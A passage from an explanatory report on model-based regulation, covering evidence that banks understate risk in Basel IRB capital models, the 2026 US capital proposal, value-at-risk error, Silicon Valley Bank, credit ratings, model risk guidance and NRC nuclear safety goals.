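| Loss minus the average loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |

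Both results match the Committee's table in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). On a $100 million loan, halving the probability of default (PD) lowers the capital requirement by about a quarter, from about $7.4 million to $5.6 million. The requirement is proportional to loss given default (LGD), so halving the LGD estimate would halve the requirement.

The regulator's part of the calculation also contains judgments. The Basel Committee chose the 99.9% level partly to protect against errors in the banks' estimates. It wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone, because accounting for the rest of the portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The formula therefore assumes that a bank is well diversified, and supervisors have to deal with any bank that lends mainly to, say, shipping companies. The Committee set the correlations for household loans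 partly by working backwards from large banks' own capital figures.

An understated PD is much harder to detect than an understated trading VaR. A supervisor can compare VaR with about 250 daily results a year, but a loan portfolio produces only one default rate a year, and that rate is usually below its long-run average. Suppose a bank has a very large number of borrowers whose true PD is 1%. Under the formula's assumptions, the default rate is below 0.48% in half of all years, because a few very bad years pull up the average. A bank that reported half the true PD, 0.5%, would still see fewer defaults than it predicted in just over half of all years.

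### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

A direct test therefore needs many loans and some way to allow for the state of the economy. *The limits of model-based regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (first circulated in 2014 and published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022), used loan-level data from Germany. Banks there moved to the IRB approach in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the new approach with loans still under the old one. They found that the PDs banks used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

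If a bank reports a 1% probability of default for a corporate loan and the true figure is 1.5% to 2%, the risk weight should be between 106% and 115% instead of 92%. The bank then holds 13% to 20% too little capital against the loan.

The recession probably doesn't fully explain why the banks' estimates were too low. German banks began to adopt the model-based approach in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Because a probability of default is supposed to be an average over good years and bad, even an honest estimate will look too low in a recession. But a recession should also have affected loans under the traditional approach, and *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which also uses the German credit register, reports no such prediction error for those loans.

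Two further results in *The limits of model-based regulation* make an innocent explanation less likely. Loans that banks made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet their risk weights were significantly lower. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that the people who priced them recognized a risk that was missing from the regulatory estimates. Behn and colleagues also found that the reform reduced large banks' capital charges and that these banks expanded lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the old approach.

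### Different estimates for the same borrower

When several banks share a loan, their PDs for the borrower should be similar, because they are all estimating the chance that the same company defaults. Their LGDs can reasonably differ, because some banks are better at recovering debts. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential US supervisory data on such syndicated loans. Their sample covers 15 very large banks, 14,870 loans and 7,569 borrowers from the second quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2013. For each loan and quarter, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD among the banks that reported one.

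Some banks consistently reported low probabilities of default (PDs) and others consistently reported high ones. At the extremes, banks' PDs averaged 25% below the median and 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. A Tier 1 capital ratio (core capital relative to risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower. Estimates of loss given default (LGD) showed no such relationship.

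Across whole portfolios, PDs at banks with low and high capital differed by up to about one percentage point, which Plosser and Santos say could change risk-weighted assets by as much as a third. The Committee's table suggests an effect this large occurs only for fairly safe borrowers. Lowering a PD from 1.5% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight by 34%, but lowering it from 5% to 4% cuts it by only 7%.

There are several innocent reasons why weakly capitalized banks might report low PDs, and Plosser and Santos tested most of them:

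- Such banks may simply be more relaxed about risk. But the pattern also appears when the same bank's capital ratio changes over time.
- They may be unskilled at modelling. That would make their estimates inaccurate, but it gives no reason for the errors to be mostly on the low side.
- They may join only those loans that they consider unusually safe. But the pattern is at least as strong among banks that had just arranged a loan, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and the relationship with the borrower.

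The bias was also larger where it would save more capital or be harder to detect, as with large loans and borrowers that are not publicly traded. The default probabilities reported by weakly capitalized banks explained less of the interest rates they charged, so these banks seem to have left relevant information out of their estimates. Plosser and Santos (2018) reached the same main conclusions in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*.

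Comparing a bank's estimate with the median shows only whether it is low relative to its peers, not which bank is right. The average loan had 2.4 reporting banks, and when there are two, the median is halfway between their estimates, so a low estimate from one makes the other look high. Some banks in the sample were still on a trial run, during which their models did not yet determine their capital. They had a reason to build a favorable model for later use, but it brought no immediate saving.

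Other studies found wide disagreement without such a clear pattern. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks assigned substantially different default probabilities to loans they shared, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, linked disagreement about the same loan to differences in credit models, incentives and access to private information. A bank that knows a borrower well may have a good reason to report a different estimate.

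In 2013 the Basel Committee published its own comparison, for which 32 large banks assessed the same governments, banks and large companies. The banks ranked these borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the level of risk. The Committee calculated that these differences could move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, although the effect was smaller for most banks. According to *BIS renews claims of capital 'gaming'*, the BIS has since cited a difference of up to 4% for identical portfolios and argued for limits on internal models to deter gaming. The 4% figure is probably the same spread, measured from the lowest ratio to the highest.

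### Risk weights after approval

If banks use their models to lower their capital requirements, average risk weights should fall once a supervisor approves the models. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2013), Mariathasan and Merrouche, who also co-wrote the study of VaR modelling choices, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. All of the banks received approval between 2007 and 2010. Risk-weighted assets fell from an average of 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%, which raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

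The fall alone proves little, because lower requirements were one of the approach's stated goals. Mariathasan and Merrouche considered four explanations: banks had moved into safer loans, they were measuring risk better, their models contained unintentional errors, or they were manipulating the weights. They favor manipulation as part of the explanation for three main reasons. The fall was concentrated among weakly capitalized banks. It was smaller in countries with stricter rules on external audit, and larger where the supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. Among banks that later failed or needed rescue, average risk weights rose beforehand only at those without approved models, and fell at weakly capitalized banks with approved models.

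The evidence against the other explanations is uneven. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loans banks held, their sample shrank to 148 observations and the average effect was no longer statistically significant, although the effect among weakly capitalized banks remained. They argue against honest error on the grounds that weakly capitalized banks did not report more bad loans after approval, but they acknowledge that a weak bank may also be slow to classify a loan as bad. The result about failed banks is harder to dismiss, though it does not show whether those banks hid their risk or failed to see it.

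### The industry's reply

Banks and their advisers reply that risk weights should differ, because a bank that lends against houses at half their value is safer than one that lends to property developers. They are right about much of the variation. In the same 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of the differences in average risk weights to differences in the banks' assets.

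*The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments*, a Europe Economics report that the bank lobby group AFME distributed, used data on changes banks had made to their IRB models to look for links with the usual suspected motives for gaming them, such as a shortage of capital or a high cost of raising it. It found none. It concluded that gaming cannot be common practice and that drastic action against the IRB approach would be unjustified, but accepted that an individual bank might still do it.

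This result is weaker than it sounds because a study of model changes can miss banks whose models were favorable from the start, or that keep the same model but choose generous inputs. Finding no link in one dataset also doesn't show that none exists, particularly when Plosser and Santos found one with a more direct test, comparing estimates for the same borrowers. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every model change that saves capital as gaming.

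Differences in method explain another part of the variation. Large companies, banks and governments default so rarely that two modellers can easily estimate default probabilities of 0.05% and 0.10% for the same borrower, which give risk weights of about 20% and 30%. National supervisors also set different rules for making these estimates. Such differences can greatly affect a bank's capital even when no one has a bad motive.

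Incentives probably explain the smaller part of the disagreement between banks' estimates, but only that part makes capital lowest where it is most needed. On Plosser and Santos's average estimate, a bank whose capital ratio is three percentage points below a competitor's would report a probability of default about 0.2 percentage points lower for the same borrower. If the competitor reports 1%, the lower estimate reduces the bank's risk weight by roughly 8%. This is less than the largest differences in the Basel Committee's comparison, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

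A supervisor who finds a low estimate often cannot tell why it is low. The European Central Bank (ECB) faced this problem in its Targeted Review of Internal Models, completed in 2021. In 200 inspections at 65 banks, its teams found more than 5,800 shortcomings. The corrections raised risk-weighted assets under the inspected models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Honest errors should make estimates too high about as often as too low, so a correction this one-sided is suspicious. But inspectors look mainly for missing capital, and they often require an extra margin where data are scarce. Both practices would raise the total even if every bank had been honest. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models once they had fixed the problems.

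### The US proposal of March 2026

US regulators have proposed a more drastic remedy. The largest US banks currently calculate their capital ratios twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models under the "advanced approaches", and must meet the minimum on both. Their credit models therefore cannot lower their capital requirement below the standard one, so they have less reason than European banks to understate risk.

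On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed to abolish the advanced approaches. Their first attempt, in 2023, met what the law firm Debevoise (2026) describes as a "significant backlash". Under the 2026 proposal, the largest banks would make a single calculation, and regulators would set the risk weights for loans using facts such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. The proposal would also replace banks' models of operational risk (losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures) with a charge based on the volume of business.

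The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would still let banks use their own models for trading risk. The proposals would replace VaR with expected shortfall in these models and add a new standard method as a fallback.

Federal Reserve staff explain the reasons in a memo to the Board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). They write that the advanced approaches have added complexity and burden "without commensurate benefits", and that standard weights are simpler and give more consistent results across banks. The annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates each large bank's losses in a severe recession, would make up for some of the lost sensitivity to risk. For trading, they argue that internal models capture risk more accurately when the data and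 the models are good. Their case against the credit models is based more on burden and consistency than on gaming. The evidence about gaming also supports treating trading differently, because daily results make a trading model much easier to check.

The proposal would raise capital charges for trading and lower them for traditional lending. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the lower lending charges would offset most of the increase from trading, leaving the largest banks' requirements for common equity, the highest-quality form of capital, 1.4% higher. A companion proposal would reduce the surcharge on the banks whose failure would do the most damage. That would cut requirements by 3.8%, so the two proposals together would lower them by 2.4%. Planned changes to the stress test would bring the total reduction to 4.8%. The staff defend the reduction as moderate, given that large banks have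 more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis.

One Federal Reserve governor voted against the proposals, and the comment period ran until June 18, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). On September 30, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to its stress test. The 4.8% estimate assumed the changes as first proposed, so it may need revising. The capital rules were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Board to vote on them before the end of the year, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *Bowman* (2026).

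## Errors in the approved measure that no one intended

Some banks seem to understate their risk on purpose, but even a bank that reports honestly can hold too little capital, because the approved measure may itself be wrong.

### How little a year of data shows about a 1% tail

A year of trading contains only two or three of the losses that determine a 99% VaR. Suppose a bank replays the past year's price changes on its current portfolio and takes the third-worst result as its VaR. If daily results are independent, the chance that tomorrow's loss will exceed this VaR averages 1.2%, close to the intended 1%. But the chance for any one year's estimate depends on whether that year happened to be calm or rough, and it falls between 0.3% and 2.5% in nine cases out of ten, even if the bank makes no mistake.

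Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, studied how far such estimates vary by chance. They used a distribution with fat tails, similar to those of many share prices. If the true risk is 100, 99% of the estimates fall within these ranges:

| | One year of daily data | Four years of daily data |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 64 to 216 | 76 to 143 |
| Expected shortfall | 48 to 272 | 65 to 187 |

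With a multiplier of 3, a bank that uses one year of data could have a capital charge anywhere from 192 to 648 for the same portfolio. Averaging VaR over 60 days does little to narrow this range, because estimates on consecutive days use almost all the same data. The multiplier does absorb much of the error, since even 192 is nearly twice the true VaR.

Backtesting cannot distinguish a bank that understates its risk through bad luck from one that does so deliberately. Under the same fat-tailed distribution, losses exceed 64 on about 3.1% of days, so a bank that arrived at 64 by bad luck would have exceptions at the same rate as the bank in the earlier example that deliberately reported 80 instead of 100. If both banks kept their estimates for a year, the supervisor would expect about eight exceptions from each.

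Using more data narrows the range, but older prices may come from a market that no longer exists. Danielsson and Zhou recommend that banks report a confidence interval with every risk figure, which the Basel rules on trading risk have never emphasized. They also conclude that VaR is statistically better than expected shortfall, and that in most cases the only reason to prefer expected shortfall is that it is harder to manipulate. By switching to expected shortfall, the Basel Committee therefore gave up some precision to limit manipulation. This may well be worth it, even though the 20% understatement that Begley and colleagues estimated is smaller than the sampling error in a single year's VaR. Sampling errors go in both directions and partly average out across banks and years, whereas deliberate understatement is largest at the banks with the least capital.

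### Accepted models disagree most in a crisis

Banks must also choose a type of model, and that choice matters most when markets are in trouble. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) applied six common methods to the same US shares and indices for each day from 1974 to 2012, then divided the highest of the six VaR figures by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means the methods agree.

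For the S&P 500 share index, the ratio averaged 1.76. It peaked at about 2 in the 2001 recession, 4.7 in the 1998 Russian crisis, 6.7 in the recession of 2007–2009 and 9.5 in the 1987 crash. For shares in AIG, an insurer that needed government help in 2008, it reached 13.9.

Much of the gap comes from how fast each method reacts. Suppose a portfolio has had a steady daily volatility of 1% and then loses 20% in one day, roughly what the S&P 500 lost on October 19, 1987. A method that weights each of the past 1,000 days equally raises its volatility estimate only to about 1.2%, while one that gives the latest day a weight of 6%, a common setting, raises it to 5%. If the portfolio is now worth $100, its 99% VaR is about $2.75 by the first method and $11.60 by the second.

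The crisis figures describe the worst single day of each episode, but the average disagreement was also significantly greater in 1987, 1998 and 2007–2009 than in the year before each crisis. Some gap between the highest and lowest of six estimates is expected, and the ratio doesn't show which model is right. None of the six was consistently the highest or the lowest. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that these methods became standard because they performed well in normal times, which would explain why they agree then. A supervisor who approves a model in a calm year therefore learns little about how it will perform in a crisis.

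They also tested a 2013 Basel proposal, which combined expected shortfall with overlapping ten-day periods. The average ratio for the S&P 500 rose to 2.63, mainly because each extreme day can appear in up to ten overlapping periods.

### When banks with similar limits sell together

In May 2001, seven academics, including Charles Goodhart, sent the Basel Committee *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), which repeated Daníelsson's warning about banks all selling at once.

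Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same bonds and have a one-day VaR limit of $23.3 million. At a daily volatility of 1%, each bank is at its limit.

1. A shock raises volatility to 1.25%. Each bank must cut its holding to $800 million, so together they sell $2 billion of bonds.
2. The sales push prices down and volatility up to 1.5%. The limit now allows each bank only $667 million, and together they sell another $1.3 billion.
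3. The new losses enter every bank's data, which raises measured risk again.

One bank selling $200 million might hardly move the price, so its model can be accurate when it sells alone but wrong when all ten banks sell together.

Daníelsson and colleagues gave two historical examples. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as banks and hedge funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close those positions. In the 1987 crash, many institutions followed the same "portfolio insurance" strategy of selling futures as prices fell, and the futures market stopped working properly. These examples show that crowded strategies are dangerous, but they are weak evidence about VaR rules. The 1987 crash came before those rules, and many of the sales in 1998 came from automatic sell orders and the unwinding of hedges.

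The direct evidence about regulation here comes from simulations. In an unregulated market, investors who tolerate more risk buy when others have to sell. A value-at-risk (VaR) limit restricts these buyers too, so prices fall further and take longer to recover. In some simulations, the market collapses when it would have survived without the limit. These results depend on the model's assumptions. They show that VaR rules can destabilize a market, but they don't show how often this happens.

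One reply is that banks' models differ too much for all the banks to sell at once. The threefold gap between 17 banks' capital figures for an identical portfolio supports this, as does the disagreement between the six methods. A bank whose model reacts slowly would still be within its limit when a bank whose model reacts quickly had to sell. This should spread the sales out but wouldn't prevent them, because a large enough shock raises measured risk under every method.

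The capital rule also reacts slowly. If a bank's VaR jumps by 25% in a day, its 60-day average rises by only 0.4% the next day. Stressed VaR, which is based on a past crisis, need not rise at all. Pressure to sell within days must therefore come mostly from banks' own limits. Mehta and colleagues found in 2012 that half of the banks they reviewed used different models for internal and regulatory purposes. The 2001 argument looks right about the mechanism but probably overstates regulation's role in it. Later evidence is stronger for credit ratings, where many investors did rely on the same published grade.

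### Silicon Valley Bank: a sound ratio that left out the main risk

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023. At the end of 2022, its common equity was 12% of risk-weighted assets, compared with an average of 10% at other large US banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

SVB's deposits grew very quickly during the technology boom, and it invested much of the money in long-term government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These have low risk weights because they are very unlikely to default. But when interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because they pay less than new ones. SVB's main bond portfolio had a duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates would cut its value by about 6%. The portfolio was $98 billion at the end of 2021, so a rise of 2.5 points would reduce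 its value by about $15 billion. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that by the end of 2022 the losses on this portfolio had passed $15 billion, while the bank's tangible common equity was $11.8 billion.

These losses did not reduce the capital ratio. SVB had classified 78% of its securities as "held to maturity", and under accounting rules banks value such bonds at their original cost, adjusted over time. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a bank that holds a sound bond to maturity gets its money back whatever happens to the price in the meantime. But SVB could hold its bonds to maturity only if its depositors stayed, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit.

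On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise new capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day, almost three times the bank's equity, and another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports an estimated cost of $16.1 billion to the deposit insurance fund.

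SVB disclosed the losses on its bonds in its public accounts, but only one of the 24 analysts covering its shares at the start of March recommended selling. The inspector general found that examiners had not looked closely enough at how rising rates were affecting the bonds. In its own review, the Federal Reserve described its supervision as "overly focused on oversight requirements rather than the underlying risks". A good capital ratio may have made the disclosed losses easier to overlook.

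Requiring SVB to count losses on its "available for sale" securities in its capital would have changed little. US rules let the bank leave them out. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) reports a Federal Reserve estimate that counting them would have cut SVB's common equity by $1.9 billion, lowering its ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets by 1.7 percentage points. The bank would still have qualified as "well capitalized", because 85% of its securities losses were on bonds it was holding to maturity. Counting those losses, about $15 billion, would have lowered the ratio by about 13 percentage points, ignoring tax, which is more than SVB's entire ratio.

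A 2023 proposal, which was never finalized, would have made all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count losses on available-for-sale securities, but not those on held-to-maturity bonds. Banks could have avoided much of its effect by reclassifying securities as held-to-maturity. During 2022, they moved $900 billion of securities into that category, which kept $175 billion of losses out of their accounts. Banks with less capital were more likely to do this. Banks can therefore game a metric by exploiting an unintended omission once they notice it.

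SVB's capital ratio failed, but the bank had also removed its hedges against rising rates, and its depositors were unusually likely to run. In one comparison cited by the Congressional Research Service, 10% of banks had larger unrealized losses than SVB, but only 1% had a higher share of uninsured deposits. A ratio that included the bond losses would probably have forced SVB to act sooner, but it would still not have measured the risk of a run. Reactor risk calculations similarly leave out accidents that nobody has modelled.

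### Credit ratings as a legal measure of risk

A credit rating is a private agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA the best. Ratings became a regular part of US financial rules in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission began designating agencies whose grades counted for regulatory purposes. A financial firm could then meet some of its capital requirements by holding highly rated securities. In a 2011 review of its own rules, the Federal Reserve found 46 references to ratings, most of them in its capital requirements.

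The companies that issue securities usually pay for the ratings. Soroushian (2016), in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, quotes a 1995 warning by Thomas McGuire, an executive at the rating agency Moody's, that issuers were coming to pay for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. Soroushian reviews three studies of what followed:

- Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that rating standards for securities backed by subprime and other nontraditional mortgages declined between early 2005 and mid-2007.
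- Kisgen and Strahan studied DBRS, an agency that gained official status in 2003. Afterwards, securities rose in value if DBRS rated them higher than other agencies did and the higher rating reduced regulatory requirements.
- Stanton and Wallace studied a 2002 rule that lowered banks' capital requirements for highly rated securities backed by commercial mortgages. Prices of these securities rose relative to similar corporate bonds, but those of lower-rated ones did not. Agencies also upgraded commercial mortgage securities much faster than comparable residential ones, whose capital rules had not changed.

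The price evidence is good reason to think that investors valued a rating for its regulatory benefit as well as its information. The faster upgrades are less conclusive, because commercial mortgages may have become safer than residential ones in those years.

The error was not entirely innocent, because the agencies had a reason to rate generously. Some banks also used ratings to game the rules. AIG reported in 2007 that it had sold $379 billion of credit protection to financial institutions for "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". But a bank that trusted an AAA rating in good faith and held the required capital was relying on the same faulty measure. When the agencies began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007, they set off fire sales. The academics had predicted something close to this in 2001, but with a shared VaR model instead of a shared rating. Their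 response also called the reliance on rating agencies misguided.

In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. In *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, De Pascalis (2016) notes how hard it was to find a substitute that everyone would accept. Soroushian groups the replacements into three types.

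| Replacement | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A definition that the firm applies itself | A bond is investment grade if the issuer has "adequate capacity" to meet its commitments | Firms have a reason to judge their own assets generously |
| A formula from the regulator | Capital for a mortgage security depends on the underlying loans, the share in arrears and who takes losses first | Late payments count only after they occur, and firms can look for securities that the formula treats too kindly |
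| A grade from another third party | Capital for government debt depends on country-risk scores from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries | The OECD itself warns that its scores do not measure the risk of lending to governments |

Removing ratings also made some rules cruder. Basel II sorted corporate bonds into four risk classes by rating, but the US version of Basel III has only one class, so choosing a safer bond doesn't lower a bank's capital requirement. The same was true under the 1988 agreement. State insurance regulators, whom the federal law does not bind, still use ratings for most bonds, although since 2009 they have paid asset managers to model losses on mortgage securities.

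### Supervisors' guidance on model risk

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on how banks should manage errors in their own models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, introduced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

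In the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies define model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", including sound models that a bank misuses. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, which involves three kinds of work:

- Reviewers examine the design, including the assumptions and the choice of data.
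- They compare the model's output with real outcomes, for example by backtesting.
- They keep monitoring the model as products and markets change.

The agencies also call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough influence to get it fixed. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model shows why influence matters, because its reviewers were under pressure to approve it quickly. The new guidance still lets a bank use a model before validation when the business need is urgent, provided the bank takes extra care, such as by limiting the model's use.

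Good validation should catch a wrong formula and can show how uncertain an estimate is, but it is much less useful against errors that banks share. The agencies ask each bank to consider whether its models rely on common data or assumptions, but a bank's reviewers cannot see which assets other banks' models will lead them to sell. The guidance also applies to models that banks use, so it would not have corrected the regulator-defined capital ratio that left out SVB's bond losses.

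The agencies acknowledge that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation. They describe the guidance as unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Generative AI and AI agents are outside its scope because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks must decide for themselves how to control them. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on how banks should manage the risks of AI models.

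## Nuclear safety goals: from a health objective to a calculated accident frequency

A bank can test its trading model against about 250 results a year, but nuclear regulators have only three major power plant accidents to learn from, so most of what they know about severe accidents comes from calculation. Until 1975, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a whole plant. US regulators relied on conservative engineering rules and did not say directly how safe a plant had to be. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explain its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* covers the work from the first trial goals in 1980 to the final policy statement of August 1986.

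### From 0.1% to two yearly figures

The 1986 policy contains two quantitative health objectives (QHOs):

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

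The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The percentage is therefore a judgment, much like the Basel Committee's multiplier of 3.

In the 1970s data behind the NRC's figures, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, roughly half of them in motor vehicles. The yearly cancer death rate was 1.8 in 1,000, which the agency rounded up to 2. The objectives then become:

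0.001 × 5×10^-4 = 5×10^-7 prompt deaths per person per year

0.001 × 2×10^-3 = 2×10^-6 cancer deaths per person per year

The NRC has kept both figures although the death rates have changed. By 2022, according to White, the accident rate had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, mostly because of drug overdoses, and the cancer rate had fallen to 1.4 in 1,000. Updating the figures would loosen the first objective by 36% and tighten the second by 30%. This is a mild case of ossification, because the uncertainties in the accident calculations are far larger than these changes.

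A 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have lowered the average by including many people who would receive little radiation. The final policy is stricter because it uses 10 miles. But both of its health objectives are averages per person, so they don't limit the total number of deaths. A plant with 10,000 people living within 10 miles and one with 300,000 would both meet the cancer objective at a risk of 2×10^-6 per person per year. The first would cause an average of 0.02 deaths a year and the second 0.6.

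### A small risk assessment, step by step

To compare a plant with these objectives, analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

The table shows one path through such an "event tree", with invented numbers. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant still needs electricity to cool it. If the grid fails, either of two diesel generators can supply the electricity. Each has a 2% chance of failing.

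| Step | Probability | Yearly frequency if the generators fail independently | Yearly frequency with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power (initiating event) | 0.05 a year | 5×10^-2 | 5×10^-2 |
| Both generators fail | 0.0004, or 0.0023 with a common cause | 2×10^-5 | 1.2×10^-4 |
| Nobody restores power in time (core damage) | 0.25 | 5×10^-6 | 2.9×10^-5 |
| The containment building fails early (large release) | 0.1 | 5×10^-7 | 2.9×10^-6 |
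| A given person nearby dies promptly | 0.03 | 1.5×10^-8 | 8.7×10^-8 |

If the generators fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The last column shows the case where one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance error. The chance of losing both is then 0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.0023, which makes every later figure almost six times as high.

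A common cause also reduces the benefit of adding equipment. If the generators failed independently, a third one would cut the core damage frequency (CDF) from 5×10^-6 to 1×10^-7. If the common cause disables all three, the third generator cuts the CDF only from 2.9×10^-5 to 2.5×10^-5.

A real PRA adds up a very large number of such paths. Level 1 of the analysis covers accidents up to core damage, Level 2 covers the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 covers the effects on people and land. For Surry, a plant in Virginia, the NRC calculated a mean CDF of 4.0×10^-5 per year, with a 5% lower bound of 6.8×10^-6 and a 95% upper bound of 1.3×10^-4. The upper bound is 19 times the lower, and the bounds cover only the uncertainties the analysts thought to include.

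### Working back from deaths to core damage

A Level 3 PRA takes too much work to repeat for every decision about every plant, so the NRC uses two substitutes from earlier in the event tree. These are the CDF and the large early release frequency (LERF), which is the yearly frequency of accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have evacuated. White retraces how the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) connects these substitutes to the health objectives. NRC staff divided each objective by the chance that a very bad accident would kill a given person nearby.

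| | LERF | CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective | 5×10^-7 (prompt death) | 2×10^-6 (cancer death) |
| Chance that the accident kills a given person | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Objective divided by that chance | 1.7×10^-5 | 5×10^-4 |
| After rounding down | 10^-5 | 10^-4 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reactor is like Surry Unit 1, a pressurized water reactor with a thermal output of 2,441 megawatts. Both chances of death come from that one plant's PRA.
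- A single, very severe accident sequence accounts for all the risk.
- For the LERF, the containment fails early and badly, before people can leave.
- For the CDF, every core damage accident leads to a large release, as if the containment never worked. People have already evacuated, so the only deaths are from cancer.

Most of these assumptions are very cautious. The sequence behind the 0.03 contributed only 8% of Surry's calculated risk of prompt death, and the one behind the 0.004 only 0.2% of its cancer risk. The assumption about reactor size is less cautious. If the chance of death rises in proportion to power, a reactor of about 4,100 megawatts would use up all the margin left by rounding the LERF, and one US reactor, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, is larger. The health objective hardly restricts very small reactors. By the same crude scaling, a 5-megawatt microreactor could melt its core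 about once every four years and still meet the cancer objective. No regulator would accept that, so the CDF target must also reflect a wish to prevent accidents that kill nobody.

The derivation also makes the targets look more scientific in origin than they were. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the NRC, proposed 10^-4 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. It thought earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make a much lower frequency hard to demonstrate with confidence, so it wanted a separate limit on releases. The commissioners included 10^-4 in their 1983 draft but left it out of the 1986 policy. In 1990 they approved it as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", while ruling that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The number did not come from the 2007 calculation, which shows only that 10^-4 is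 strict enough to protect people near a plant like Surry.

The release target changed more. The 1986 policy suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". NRC staff spent several years working on a definition based on whether a release could kill someone off-site. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop. The industry's Electric Power Research Institute introduced the large *early* release in 1995, and the NRC adopted it with a limit of 10^-5 per reactor-year. For new designs, the NRC kept the older release target until the owner first loads fuel, along with a 10% limit on the chance that the containment fails after core damage.

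The policy statement was harder to change. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, sent the commissioners a revised text that would have included CDF and LERF. They rejected it, preferring a fuller revision later. As of August 2025, the statement had not changed since 1986, and the commissioners had also refused to make the health objectives legally binding for new reactors.

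### How the NRC uses the numbers to judge plant changes

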